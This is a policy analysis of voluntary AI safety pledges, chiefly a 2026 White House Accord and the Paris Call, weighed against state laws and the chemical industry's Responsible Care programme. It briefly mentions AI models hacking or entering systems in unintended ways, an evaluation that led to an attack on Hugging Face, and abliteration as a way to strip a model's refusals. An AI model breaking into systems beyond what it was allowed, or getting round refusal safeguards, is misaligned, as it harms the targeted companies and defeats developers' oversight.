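The Accord is only 308 words long, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. The signatories begin by stating their belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They also say they believe each company "should" put in place four layers of controls and audits. The table summarises these layers, based on the wording in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

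| Layer | What each company should do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems "in unintended ways" | What makes controls "robust", and which results count as a failure |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The team's size, powers and distance from the people building the model |
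| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what they may see, how they test and whether anyone publishes the results |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and ensure that the company fixes problems | What the directors must do about a serious finding |

The first layer covers a model's capabilities and its alignment, which usually means how closely its behaviour matches what its developers want. The signatories did not define alignment, and Luiza Jarovsky noted in Nautilus that they proposed no way to measure it. "Unintended" is also hard to apply. A company that tests a model's hacking ability wants the model to hack something, so whether an attack was unintended depends on which targets the company meant to allow. If the company never wrote down those targets, it can decide afterwards whether the attack was unintended.

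The promise about hacking is still the most definite part of the first layer, because the signatories specify an outcome to prevent. If a model breaks into another company's systems against its developer's wishes, the developer's controls have failed, even if they seemed well designed. The developer could reply that it promised controls designed to prevent such attacks, not controls that would always work.

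None of the four layers requires a company to delay a release while it fixes a problem that its auditor has found. Gary Marcus noted that the Accord also omits a slower pace of development, which AI companies had been advocating two weeks earlier.

The signatories use the word "will" about their own conduct only once, to say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Connor Martin, a former deputy director of CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment, pointed this out in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the Council on Foreign Relations article that compared the Accord with legally binding security agreements. He is right about the wording of the four layers, but the document's last sentence is stronger. In it, the signatories call the controls and audits critical and say that "each of our companies are committed to doing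 this". A company would have broken that commitment by never hiring an auditor, but not by hiring a weak one.

The promise to meet may matter more than it seems. Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei had recently asked the government to waive the restrictions for safety work. Martin thinks the president's signature could signal that federal antitrust officials would not object, though he says it is unclear whether Trump meant that. If he did, the Accord makes it easier for the companies to write a shared standard later. All six would presumably have to accept that standard, so it could still be only as strict as the least willing company will accept.

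### Who was the least willing signatory?

AI Central argues that the Accord asks for less than any of its six signatories had publicly demanded. This is true of at least two, but hard to confirm for all six. In September, Amodei had called for regulation of all American frontier developers, with mandatory transparency, outside audits and evaluators permanently embedded in the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed and committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators.

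Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, credits the Accord with going further than the 2023 pledge because companies committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle. The wording of the third layer is weaker, since a company should "partner with" an auditor or evaluator for independent assessments, which could mean having evaluators permanently on site or a visit once a year. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised embedded evaluators.

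The gap between what these companies wanted in September and what they signed fits the charge that joint pledges go only as far as the least willing signatory will accept. In this case, that signatory may have been the government. Trump has dismissed fears that AI could cause human extinction as a "hoax", and he told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A text that committed the administration to regulation would have needed his signature too. The charge usually blames a reluctant company, but the Accord suggests that a reluctant government can weaken a pledge in the same way.

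WBOI also reported that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had previously promised to. The Accord therefore probably changed less at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already worked with outside evaluators, than it could at a company that did not. Even Amodei sounded unsure how much it had settled, telling reporters on the day of the signing that "how we address those risks is still under discussion."

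### The case for flexible promises and outside audits

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation. He argues that companies keep the freedom to choose their methods while auditors check the results. Zuckerberg similarly said that the Accord's several layers of audits and reviews should give people more confidence in each company's technology.

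National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains the reasoning more fully. Banks and listed companies already use the same sequence of management controls, internal testing, independent testing and board oversight, so that managers are not the only judges of their own controls. AI companies know more about frontier models than any regulator does, and a requirement to have effective controls and let someone competent test them would stay current longer than a list of safeguards.

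This is a good argument for the structure, but AI auditors lack the rules and professional oversight that financial auditors have. A financial auditor compares a company's books with published accounting rules, and can lose the right to practise for approving false ones. The Accord gives AI auditors no such rules, and they answer to no professional body. National Law Review accepts that an auditor chosen by the company can still do meaningful work, but says the system's credibility will depend on how much access and independence auditors get. Representative Ro Khanna has proposed that auditors report to a federal agency, according to The News International. This would at least prevent a company from hiding a bad result.

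The critics are all scornful, but their complaints differ. Weatherall and Wheeler object that companies set the terms of their own oversight, and better wording could meet much of that objection. Marcus complained that the companies had also agreed "not to give the public a voice", and publishing the audits would partly address that complaint.

Changing the wording would not remove Martin's deeper objection, which is about money. A company can spend its next dollar on making a model more capable, which customers will pay for, or on making it more reliable and easier to understand. It has a business reason to choose safety only if safety earns as much as capability does, or if failures become expensive enough. A company that is losing money can't easily ignore what customers will pay for, and Martin cites Reuters' report that Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025, even as its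 revenue grew by more than 1,000 percent to $4.6 billion.

The argument is slightly overstated. Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some of their work after that summer's incidents, so some failures evidently already have consequences for the companies. But Martin argues that a voluntary text does nothing to increase the consequences of the next one. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the White House had known even then that "voluntary pledges alone would not be enough".

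### When a broken promise becomes deception

Defenders of the Accord can reply that existing law already supplies a penalty. Londono relies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which can act against a company that breaks a public promise even if no law required the promise. Federal law bans deceptive commercial practices. To prove deception, the FTC generally has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was important enough to affect their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

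The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order that forbids the company to repeat it, and breaking the order can be very expensive. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier FTC privacy order.

Suppose Alder, the company with the list of 40 authorised users, tells its customers that an outside firm audits its AI safety controls every year. If Alder has never hired such a firm, the FTC can ask to see the contract and Alder will have nothing to show. If Alder instead says only that its controls are "robust", the FTC must establish what customers understood by that word and then show that Alder fell short of it. Alder can probably find an expert who considers its controls robust. It can also argue that the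 word is sales talk, which no reasonable customer takes as a statement of fact.

The Accord contains both kinds of claim. Whether a company has an external auditor is a question of fact, so a signatory that advertised its compliance without hiring one would be taking a real legal risk. The FTC would find it much harder to prove deception when a claim relies on the word "robust", and harder still when it begins "we believe each company should", because a statement of opinion is misleading mainly when the speaker doesn't hold the opinion or has no basis for it.

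Another difficulty is that the Accord concerns future conduct. A company that honestly planned to appoint a board committee and later changed its mind may not have deceived anyone when it signed. The FTC's case would be stronger if the company kept citing the Accord to customers after dropping the plan. It also helps the FTC that the signatories said the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. That makes it harder for them to claim that the Accord was a private understanding with the president on which no customer would rely.

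The FTC must also be willing to bring a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the White House lunch on the day of the signing, according to AI Central. He had earlier described the companies' safety campaign as a strategy for shutting out competitors. The agency's investigation of several AI companies, which became public the day after the signing, covers how they disclose incidents and contain their models. It shows that the FTC is willing to look into these companies' conduct, but it began before the Accord existed, so it was not started to enforce it.

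This kind of enforcement gives companies more reason to be vague, because a company can lose a deception case over a promise of an annual audit by a named firm but almost certainly not over a promise to take safety seriously. A government that wants to rely on the FTC would need to insist on precise wording before the companies sign.

### Dates for the Accord

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories to discuss how to carry out the Accord. CNA reported the White House's account of the meeting, which includes the first deadlines for the companies.

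| Step | Date | Strength of the promise | What each company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" | Its members and powers |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" | The auditor and what it may see |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" | The process, and when the controls start |
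| Have "minimum internal standards" for those controls | 31 January 2027 | "Committed" | Probably the standards themselves |
| Have a board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim to" | What counts as compliance |

A company that "committed" to minimum standards and had none on 1 February would have broken its word. Because the wording for the board committee meeting is only "will aim to", a company that had not held one could say that it had tried. The softer wording is odd, because a committee meeting is one of the easiest items on the list to arrange. Some companies may first have to find suitable independent directors, but the White House could have given them a later date and still used "committed".

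The deadlines answer part of the charge of vagueness. Under the September text, a company with no auditor could say indefinitely that it was still looking for one. From 1 January, a journalist can ask all six companies who their auditor is, and a failure to answer will be informative. The deadlines also make it easier to tell whether the Accord changed anything. If a company that had never used an outside auditor hires one in the last week of December, the Accord is the most likely reason.

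They settle much less about what the companies have to do. By the end of December, a company only has to announce a process for introducing controls, and the controls could follow months later. In its account, the White House uses its firmest verb for "minimum internal standards", which are probably the least definite item. If each company writes its own, one could meet the deadline by requiring a senior engineer to approve every test that gives a model internet access, and another by requiring staff to "consider" the risks of such tests.

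The phrase might instead mean one minimum for all six companies, to be agreed at the regular meetings they promised in September. That would be easier to enforce, but it would bring back the problem of the six companies and one number. Separate standards could be stricter on average, but outsiders would need to be able to read them. The White House's account, as CNA reported it, mentions no duty to publish the standards or the audits.

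The order of the dates also creates a practical problem. Companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need any standards, so an auditor may begin work with no standards to judge the controls against. The board committees are due to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so at their first meeting they may have little to review except that the company has formed a team and signed a contract.

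The White House published this statement, and the companies did not sign it as they had signed the Accord. A company that missed a date could therefore say that officials had overstated what it agreed to. The lack of signatures would also weaken any deception case, because the FTC would want to cite the company's own words. Each company could remove the doubt by publishing the five steps and dates under its own name.

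### Another group of signatories in Paris

Six weeks after the Accord, on 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

Accounts differ on who signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted ten companies and six countries, like BetaKit before her. The official list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine of each. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc's tenth company, Sakana AI, is not on the official list, and her six countries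 do not include Japan, Sierra Leone or the United Kingdom.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. Other major developers signed just one, including Google (the Accord) and Mistral AI (the Paris Call). Because the two documents cover rather different things, a customer can't assume that one company's promises resemble another's.

The Paris signatories made three main commitments:

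- to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format;
- to accept responsibility according to each party's role, with specific duties for developers;
- to share information about serious incidents and develop early warning systems.

The Paris Call's most concrete duty for developers is to have a means of shutting down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". The Accord has no equivalent. Including internal use is valuable because it would cover evaluations like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The words "within their control" exclude copies that other people have downloaded, which no developer can switch off. For these, developers only "acknowledge the risk" that people will remove a model's safeguards, including by abliteration,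 a technique that suppresses a model's tendency to refuse requests, and recognise the importance of addressing it.

The developers' promise on outside testing is one of the clearest examples in any of the pledges of the problem of additionality, because it has so many qualifications that it may require nothing new. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets an outside group test its models can continue as before, and one that allows no outside testing could argue that this is its existing practice.

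Just before this passage, all the signatories make a much stronger promise, without the qualifier "where appropriate". They commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. A critic could hold a developer to this promise, and the developer could reply that the later passage states developers' duties more specifically. Both readings are reasonable, so a company can cite the stronger promise in public while relying on the more flexible passage in practice.

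The complaint that companies define safety for themselves also applies less to the Paris Call than to the Accord, because under the stronger passage governments would set or recognise the standards. However, the text doesn't list any standards. The pledge adds little in countries with binding rules, which companies must already obey, and companies in countries without such rules have nothing to comply with yet.

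The Paris Call goes further on incidents than the Accord, which doesn't mention reporting to outsiders, but much of its language is tentative. Its signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers, including company employees. This is one of the few duties governments have in either document, and an employee could check whether it had been kept by trying to use the channel.

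The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc's report adds that it contains no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are accurate. The text has no penalties and sets no dates for its commitments, so by December the Accord was ahead of it in that respect. Shared limits would have been difficult to agree on, since the Seoul signatories had avoided the problem by letting each company choose its own. But the governments could give the document some force without renegotiating it by publishing a list of the safety standards they recognise, because the nine companies have already promised to comply strictly with those standards.

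## Whether AI pledges have held off binding law

On the day six companies signed the White House Accord, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have required them to give the government access to new models before release. A pledge forestalls a law only if the law would have fared better without it, so the timing alone does not show that the pledge contributed to the bill's failure, though critics can easily see it that way. Companies may try to forestall a law and fail, or they may do so unintentionally if legislators see them sign a pledge and conclude that the problem is being handled.

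### Why companies would pay to avoid a law

In the 1990s, economists worked out how the threat of a law affects voluntary agreements, mostly for pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, asked whether agreements between regulators and polluters help or harm the environment. Their earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), models a firm that can agree to cut its pollution or refuse and risk a law. An agreement can save the firm money because it may choose cheaper methods than the law would allow. With a single firm, they found that some agreement always leaves both the firm and the regulator better off, but that the firm generally agrees to cut less when a law is less likely.

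Agreement is harder with several firms, because each would prefer the others to bear the burden of holding off regulation. An AI company that refuses to sign a pledge benefits as much as the signatories if legislators lose interest in regulating.

Suppose a law that would cost the AI industry 100 and benefit the public by 100 has a 40 percent chance of passing. The industry's expected loss and the public's expected gain are both 40. The companies then offer a pledge that is worth 20 to the public and cuts the law's chance of passing to 10 percent. If the law passes anyway, it replaces the pledge.

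If the pledge costs the industry C, the industry's expected cost is now 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × C. That is less than 40 whenever C is below about 33, so the companies would gain even from a pledge that cost them much more than the 20 it was worth to the public. The public's expected benefit falls from 40 to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28.

The public loses here because the chance of a law falls so far. If it had fallen only to 30 percent, the public's expected benefit would have risen to 44. The public breaks even when the chance of a law, q, is 25 percent, the solution to 100q + 20(1 − q) = 40.

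| Chance of the law after the pledge | Public's expected benefit | Industry gains if the pledge costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 40 |
| 10% | 28 | 33 |
| 25% | 40 | 20 |
| 30% | 44 | 14 |
| 40% | 52 | 0 |

At 30 percent, both sides gain if the companies can keep the pledge for less than 14. Forestalling the law also does less harm when the pledge is better. If this pledge were worth 40 to the public, people would be no worse off even if it prevented the law entirely.

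The table leaves out the possibility that an AI pledge may make a law more likely by showing legislators that its requirements are practical. If this pledge raised the chance of a law to 50 percent, the public's expected benefit would be 60. Companies that cared only about avoiding the law would not offer such a pledge if they foresaw this effect.

### Who decides to drop the law?

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that because campaigning for a law takes time and money, companies can discourage a campaign by doing enough voluntarily that it is no longer worth the effort. The economists tested part of this idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to release less. The result shows that companies respond to the threat, but it can't show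 which laws they avoided.

Their theory suggests that a token pledge shouldn't fool a well-informed public. Suppose a campaign costs the public 20 and gives the law from the earlier example its 40 percent chance. Without a pledge, the campaign has a net value of 40 − 20 = 20. With a pledge worth 20, the law would add only 80, but 40 percent of 80 is 32, which still exceeds the campaign's cost. People would stop campaigning only if the pledge were worth at least 50, which would leave them better off than campaigning without a pledge.

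When a pledge heads off a law, the public can end up worse off if someone else makes the decision or if people overestimate the pledge. A committee chairman can drop a bill without asking the people it would have protected. Voters who hear that companies have accepted outside audits may not know that the pledge lets each company choose its auditor. Vague wording makes a pledge's value hard to judge, which makes it more dangerous to accept one in place of a law.

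*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that governments may use voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition makes environmental taxes infeasible. There would then be a pledge and no tax, but the pledge would not have prevented the tax. In climate policy, however, Böhringer and Rutherford wrote that campaigns for voluntary agreements had led several wealthy countries to suspend plans for carbon dioxide taxes.

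### Europe considered codes of conduct instead of rules

The clearest attempt to replace binding AI rules with voluntary ones came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023, as the European Union was finishing its AI Act, Reuters reported that the three had agreed on a joint position about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish information about their models and would face no sanctions at first, though governments could add them later if companies violated the code.

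This is strong evidence of the governments' intent. They presented codes as an alternative to binding requirements in a nearly finished law, four months after the White House pledges and less than three weeks after the G7 published its code.

The attempt mostly failed. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on an Act with binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. All developers must document their models, and those with the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The three governments may still have weakened the result, since the European Parliament had wanted every developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. However, France and Germany also wanted to protect their own AI companies, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and might have resisted strict rules even if nobody had signed a pledge.

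The EU later used a voluntary code to help companies follow the law. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. A company can't use the code to avoid those duties, because they still apply if it refuses to sign or later leaves. When Meta refused to sign, it gave up only the easiest way to show that it was meeting them.

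A lenient code could still weaken a strict law in practice. If regulators accept adherence to the code as proof of compliance with the law, companies have good reason to lobby over the code's wording, and weak wording would let them avoid some of the regulation the law was meant to impose.

### California's veto and the law that followed

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could also have sued developers for serious harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing mainly that the federal government should handle such risks. Other opponents warned that it would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to modify. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

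Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. Neither OpenAI's main argument nor Newsom's objection depends on pledges. Companies can lobby against a law whether or not they have signed a pledge, so the veto is weak evidence that pledges have held off binding law.

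Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued for it by saying that large companies would be carrying out safety tests they had already promised to do. A company that has publicly agreed to a test can't easily tell legislators that the test is impossible or would ruin its business. It can still object to fines and lawsuits, but that is a narrower argument.

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* described the bill as "relatively strong" and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

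Several of the duties in these laws resemble earlier promises.

| Earlier promise | Binding version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Work toward" telling governments about dangerous capabilities (White House, 2023) | Biden's executive order of October 2023 | Developers of very large models had to report their red-teaming results, until Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | California's SB 53 | Large developers must follow the framework as well as publish it |
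| Publish a report on each significant new model (White House, 2023) | California's SB 53 | The report is due by the time the company deploys the model |
| Share information about new risks (White House, 2023) | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |

SB 53's deadline for reports addresses the problem behind the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company could still try to call a release experimental, because the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but it would struggle to apply that exemption to a release as wide as Google's.

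The California and New York laws are the best evidence against the claim that pledges prevent regulation. The states passed them after the main companies had signed both the White House and Seoul commitments, and wrote much of the companies' existing practice into the laws. The executive order is weaker evidence, because a president can issue one without Congress and the next can rescind it. Its binding reporting duty lasted about 15 months.

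Pledges may still have made the laws weaker. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework but, like the Seoul text, mostly leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable. A legislature that starts from what companies already publish can pass a law more easily, but the law may carry over the gaps in the pledges. SB 53 became law a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and it lacks that bill's requirement that developers hire auditors. The pledges may have contributed to the delay and the missing requirement, though the veto probably mattered much more.

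In August 2025, OpenAI made a proposal that comes closer to supporting the charge. It asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI's stated aim of avoiding duplicate requirements was reasonable, but the federal agreements were voluntary, so a company could have satisfied a state law by signing an agreement it was free to leave. SB 53 contains no general exemption of this kind.

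### What happened in Washington before the Accord

Critics of the Accord can point to its timing. On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Senator Ted Cruz objected. The White House published the Accord later that day. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

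Warner had used unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz's objection therefore doesn't show how the Senate would have voted. Cruz also didn't mention the Accord among his reasons. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that federal standards must also deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

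The bill's prospects were already poor. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as opposed to regulation. On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a Republican colleague's bill to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The same day, Everett and Gold judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone. Cruz had been negotiating a separate safety bill with the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, but those talks had stalled by the morning of the signing, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

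Given this order of events, the Accord probably did not stop a law that September. If a federal law had a 5 percent chance of passing before the elections, the public would have lost at most 5 in the earlier example, even if the pledge had eliminated that chance. The Accord's weak text also fits Segerson and Miceli's result, since companies have little reason to offer much when a law is unlikely.

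Some politicians did use the Accord as a reason for patience. Outside the White House that day, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' statement of principles and promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. Senator Thom Tillis suggested that the industry should work out what "self-imposed regs" it could operate within. For Johnson, however, the Accord was another argument for a position he already held. About two weeks before the Accord, he had warned that rushing to regulate AI would lose the race with China, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

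An earlier voluntary measure may have done more to discourage legislation. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for a government review of up to 30 days before release. When Semafor asked Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, whether Congress could pass an AI bill that year, she replied "It's June," and added that before the order, "we were willing to talk." Her answer suggests that the order made Democrats less willing to negotiate, but it's unclear whether they thought it reduced the need for a bill or resented Trump for acting alone.

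Cantwell still wanted legislation. Eight days after the companies signed the Accord, she published a plan for federal safety standards, continuous testing and independent audits, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. In November, the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The law firm expects Democrats to push for safety legislation but thinks a government divided between the parties makes its scope and timing uncertain.

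The pledge became firmer after the election, when the White House announced the Accord's first deadlines. Segerson and Miceli would expect this when the threat of a law increases. But the deadlines may also have been routine follow-up that would have happened whoever won.

### What companies want when they ask for regulation

Several leading companies have asked for the laws they are accused of avoiding. In June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman visited members of Congress to promote proposals that included mandatory model reviews. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei responded to Trump's voluntary order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters, and Amodei also called for regulation that month.

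Trump led the opposition to these calls for regulation, according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), and dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". His former AI adviser David Sacks told the companies to regulate themselves. In September 2026, the government seems to have preferred a voluntary approach more strongly than at least two of the companies that signed the Accord did.

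Companies may risk little by asking for a federal law, because Congress is unlikely to pass one. They look responsible, and legislators take the blame. Their support for state laws is harder to dismiss, because states have actually passed them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and would have had to obey the Illinois measure that it and OpenAI supported.

Companies may also want a federal law because it could replace stricter state laws, an effect known as pre-emption. For example, Lau and her co-authors describe the first draft of a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo two outside audits a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing their own laws on developing AI models.

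More than 200 state lawmakers opposed the freeze. A company could benefit from a federal law that imposed new duties but overrode state laws, if it expected the states to demand more. Even a weak law of this kind could hold back strict rules more effectively than any pledge, because a valid federal law would bind the states, which can ignore a pledge.

A company's support for federal rules that leave stricter state laws in place is therefore a better test of its intentions than its support for regulation in general. OpenAI moved toward that position in June, when it urged Congress to build on state measures. Congress may soon give companies a chance to be more specific. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting a later version of the bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Representative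 Ted Lieu is also drafting a bill that would let states go further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Signatories can have different aims, though the example treats the industry as one company with one aim. Anthropic could sign the Accord hoping that Congress would turn it into law, while another company signed hoping that Congress would not. Both could accept the text, which states only that it "may make sense" to codify the Accord's steps over time.

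### Why the missing comparison matters

To measure whether pledges have held off laws, a researcher would need to know what legislators would have done without them, which nobody can observe. Simple comparisons can mislead in either direction. Public alarm can produce both pledges and laws, as it may have done in 2023, so pledges can appear to encourage legislation even if they slightly reduce its chances. Governments may also turn to pledges because they cannot pass a law, as Lyon suggested, in which case pledges can appear to prevent laws that had no chance of passing.

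Bills that failed for other reasons suggest what might have happened without the pledges. Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a bipartisan bill on children's safety online, and it was reluctant to regulate technology companies long before the AI pledges. In Utah, a Republican's bill to require public safety plans from large AI developers passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Opposition from the president's party is enough to explain the lack of a federal law by late 2026, though the pledges may have made a small contribution.

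The case that pledges have held off binding law would be much stronger if a legislator had supported a bill, withdrawn that support after companies signed a pledge, and given the pledge as the reason. Internal company documents describing a pledge as a way to stop a particular bill would establish intent, but not whether the plan worked.

The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will be a more serious test than September 2026 of whether pledges hold off binding law, because a federal law now has a better chance of passing. Legislators will also be able to check whether the six companies met the Accord's deadlines. If they did, opponents of a bill can argue more strongly that voluntary measures are working. Supporters could reply, as Wiener did in California, that companies can hardly object to a law requiring what they already do.

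## Chemical and food companies: pledges without sanctions

AI pledges are too recent for researchers to have measured whether they reduce harm. The American chemical industry has had a voluntary safety programme since 1989, and several studies compare its members' pollution and accidents with those of other companies. England's government tried a similar approach with food and drink companies from 2011 to 2015. Neither programme had serious sanctions.

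### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984, a chemical release from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that most people, except those who lived near a plant, did not distinguish one company from another. A careful company could therefore suffer for a careless company's accident and could do little to prevent this alone.

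The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. It has ten principles and originally had six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution, plant safety, workers' health, distribution, and "product stewardship", which includes checking how suppliers and customers handle chemicals.

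The codes prescribed activities but not results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, the distribution code called for measures "appropriate to the risk level" and let each company judge what was appropriate. AI companies gave themselves the same freedom in Seoul when they promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

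### Why the association expelled nobody

Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. The association also depended on its members for money, and its board consisted of their executives.

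The association did apply some pressure. In 1996, its board decided that a committee should learn which companies were behind, and in 2000 it decided to rank members on parts of the programme and show them the ranking. Nash writes that some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure. Such resignations improve the average record of the remaining members without making the departing companies' plants cleaner.

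Chemical distributors, which store and deliver the manufacturers' products, set up a similar programme in 1991 and were much stricter. In 1995 their association expelled three companies for refusing to take part in an outside review of their policies. It later expelled nine more for refusing site audits, but kept their names secret.

The distributors' association could do this because its members had a commercial reason to accept audits. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors, and a manufacturer could drop one that performed badly. Many distributors preferred a single audit to a separate one for each manufacturer. Large customers of AI companies could create the same incentive by buying only from developers that had passed a particular audit.

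### Members polluted more for their size

King and Lenox had unusually good data because American law requires manufacturing plants that handle large enough amounts of listed toxic chemicals to report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency. Plants must report whether or not their company has joined a voluntary programme. King and Lenox matched these reports with business records to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996.

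Some chemicals are far more toxic than others, so total pounds of pollution would have been misleading. King and Lenox therefore divided the amount of each chemical by the size of accidental spill that triggers an official response, and added up the results. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that releases 5 pounds of arsenic scores 5, while one that releases 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol scores 2.

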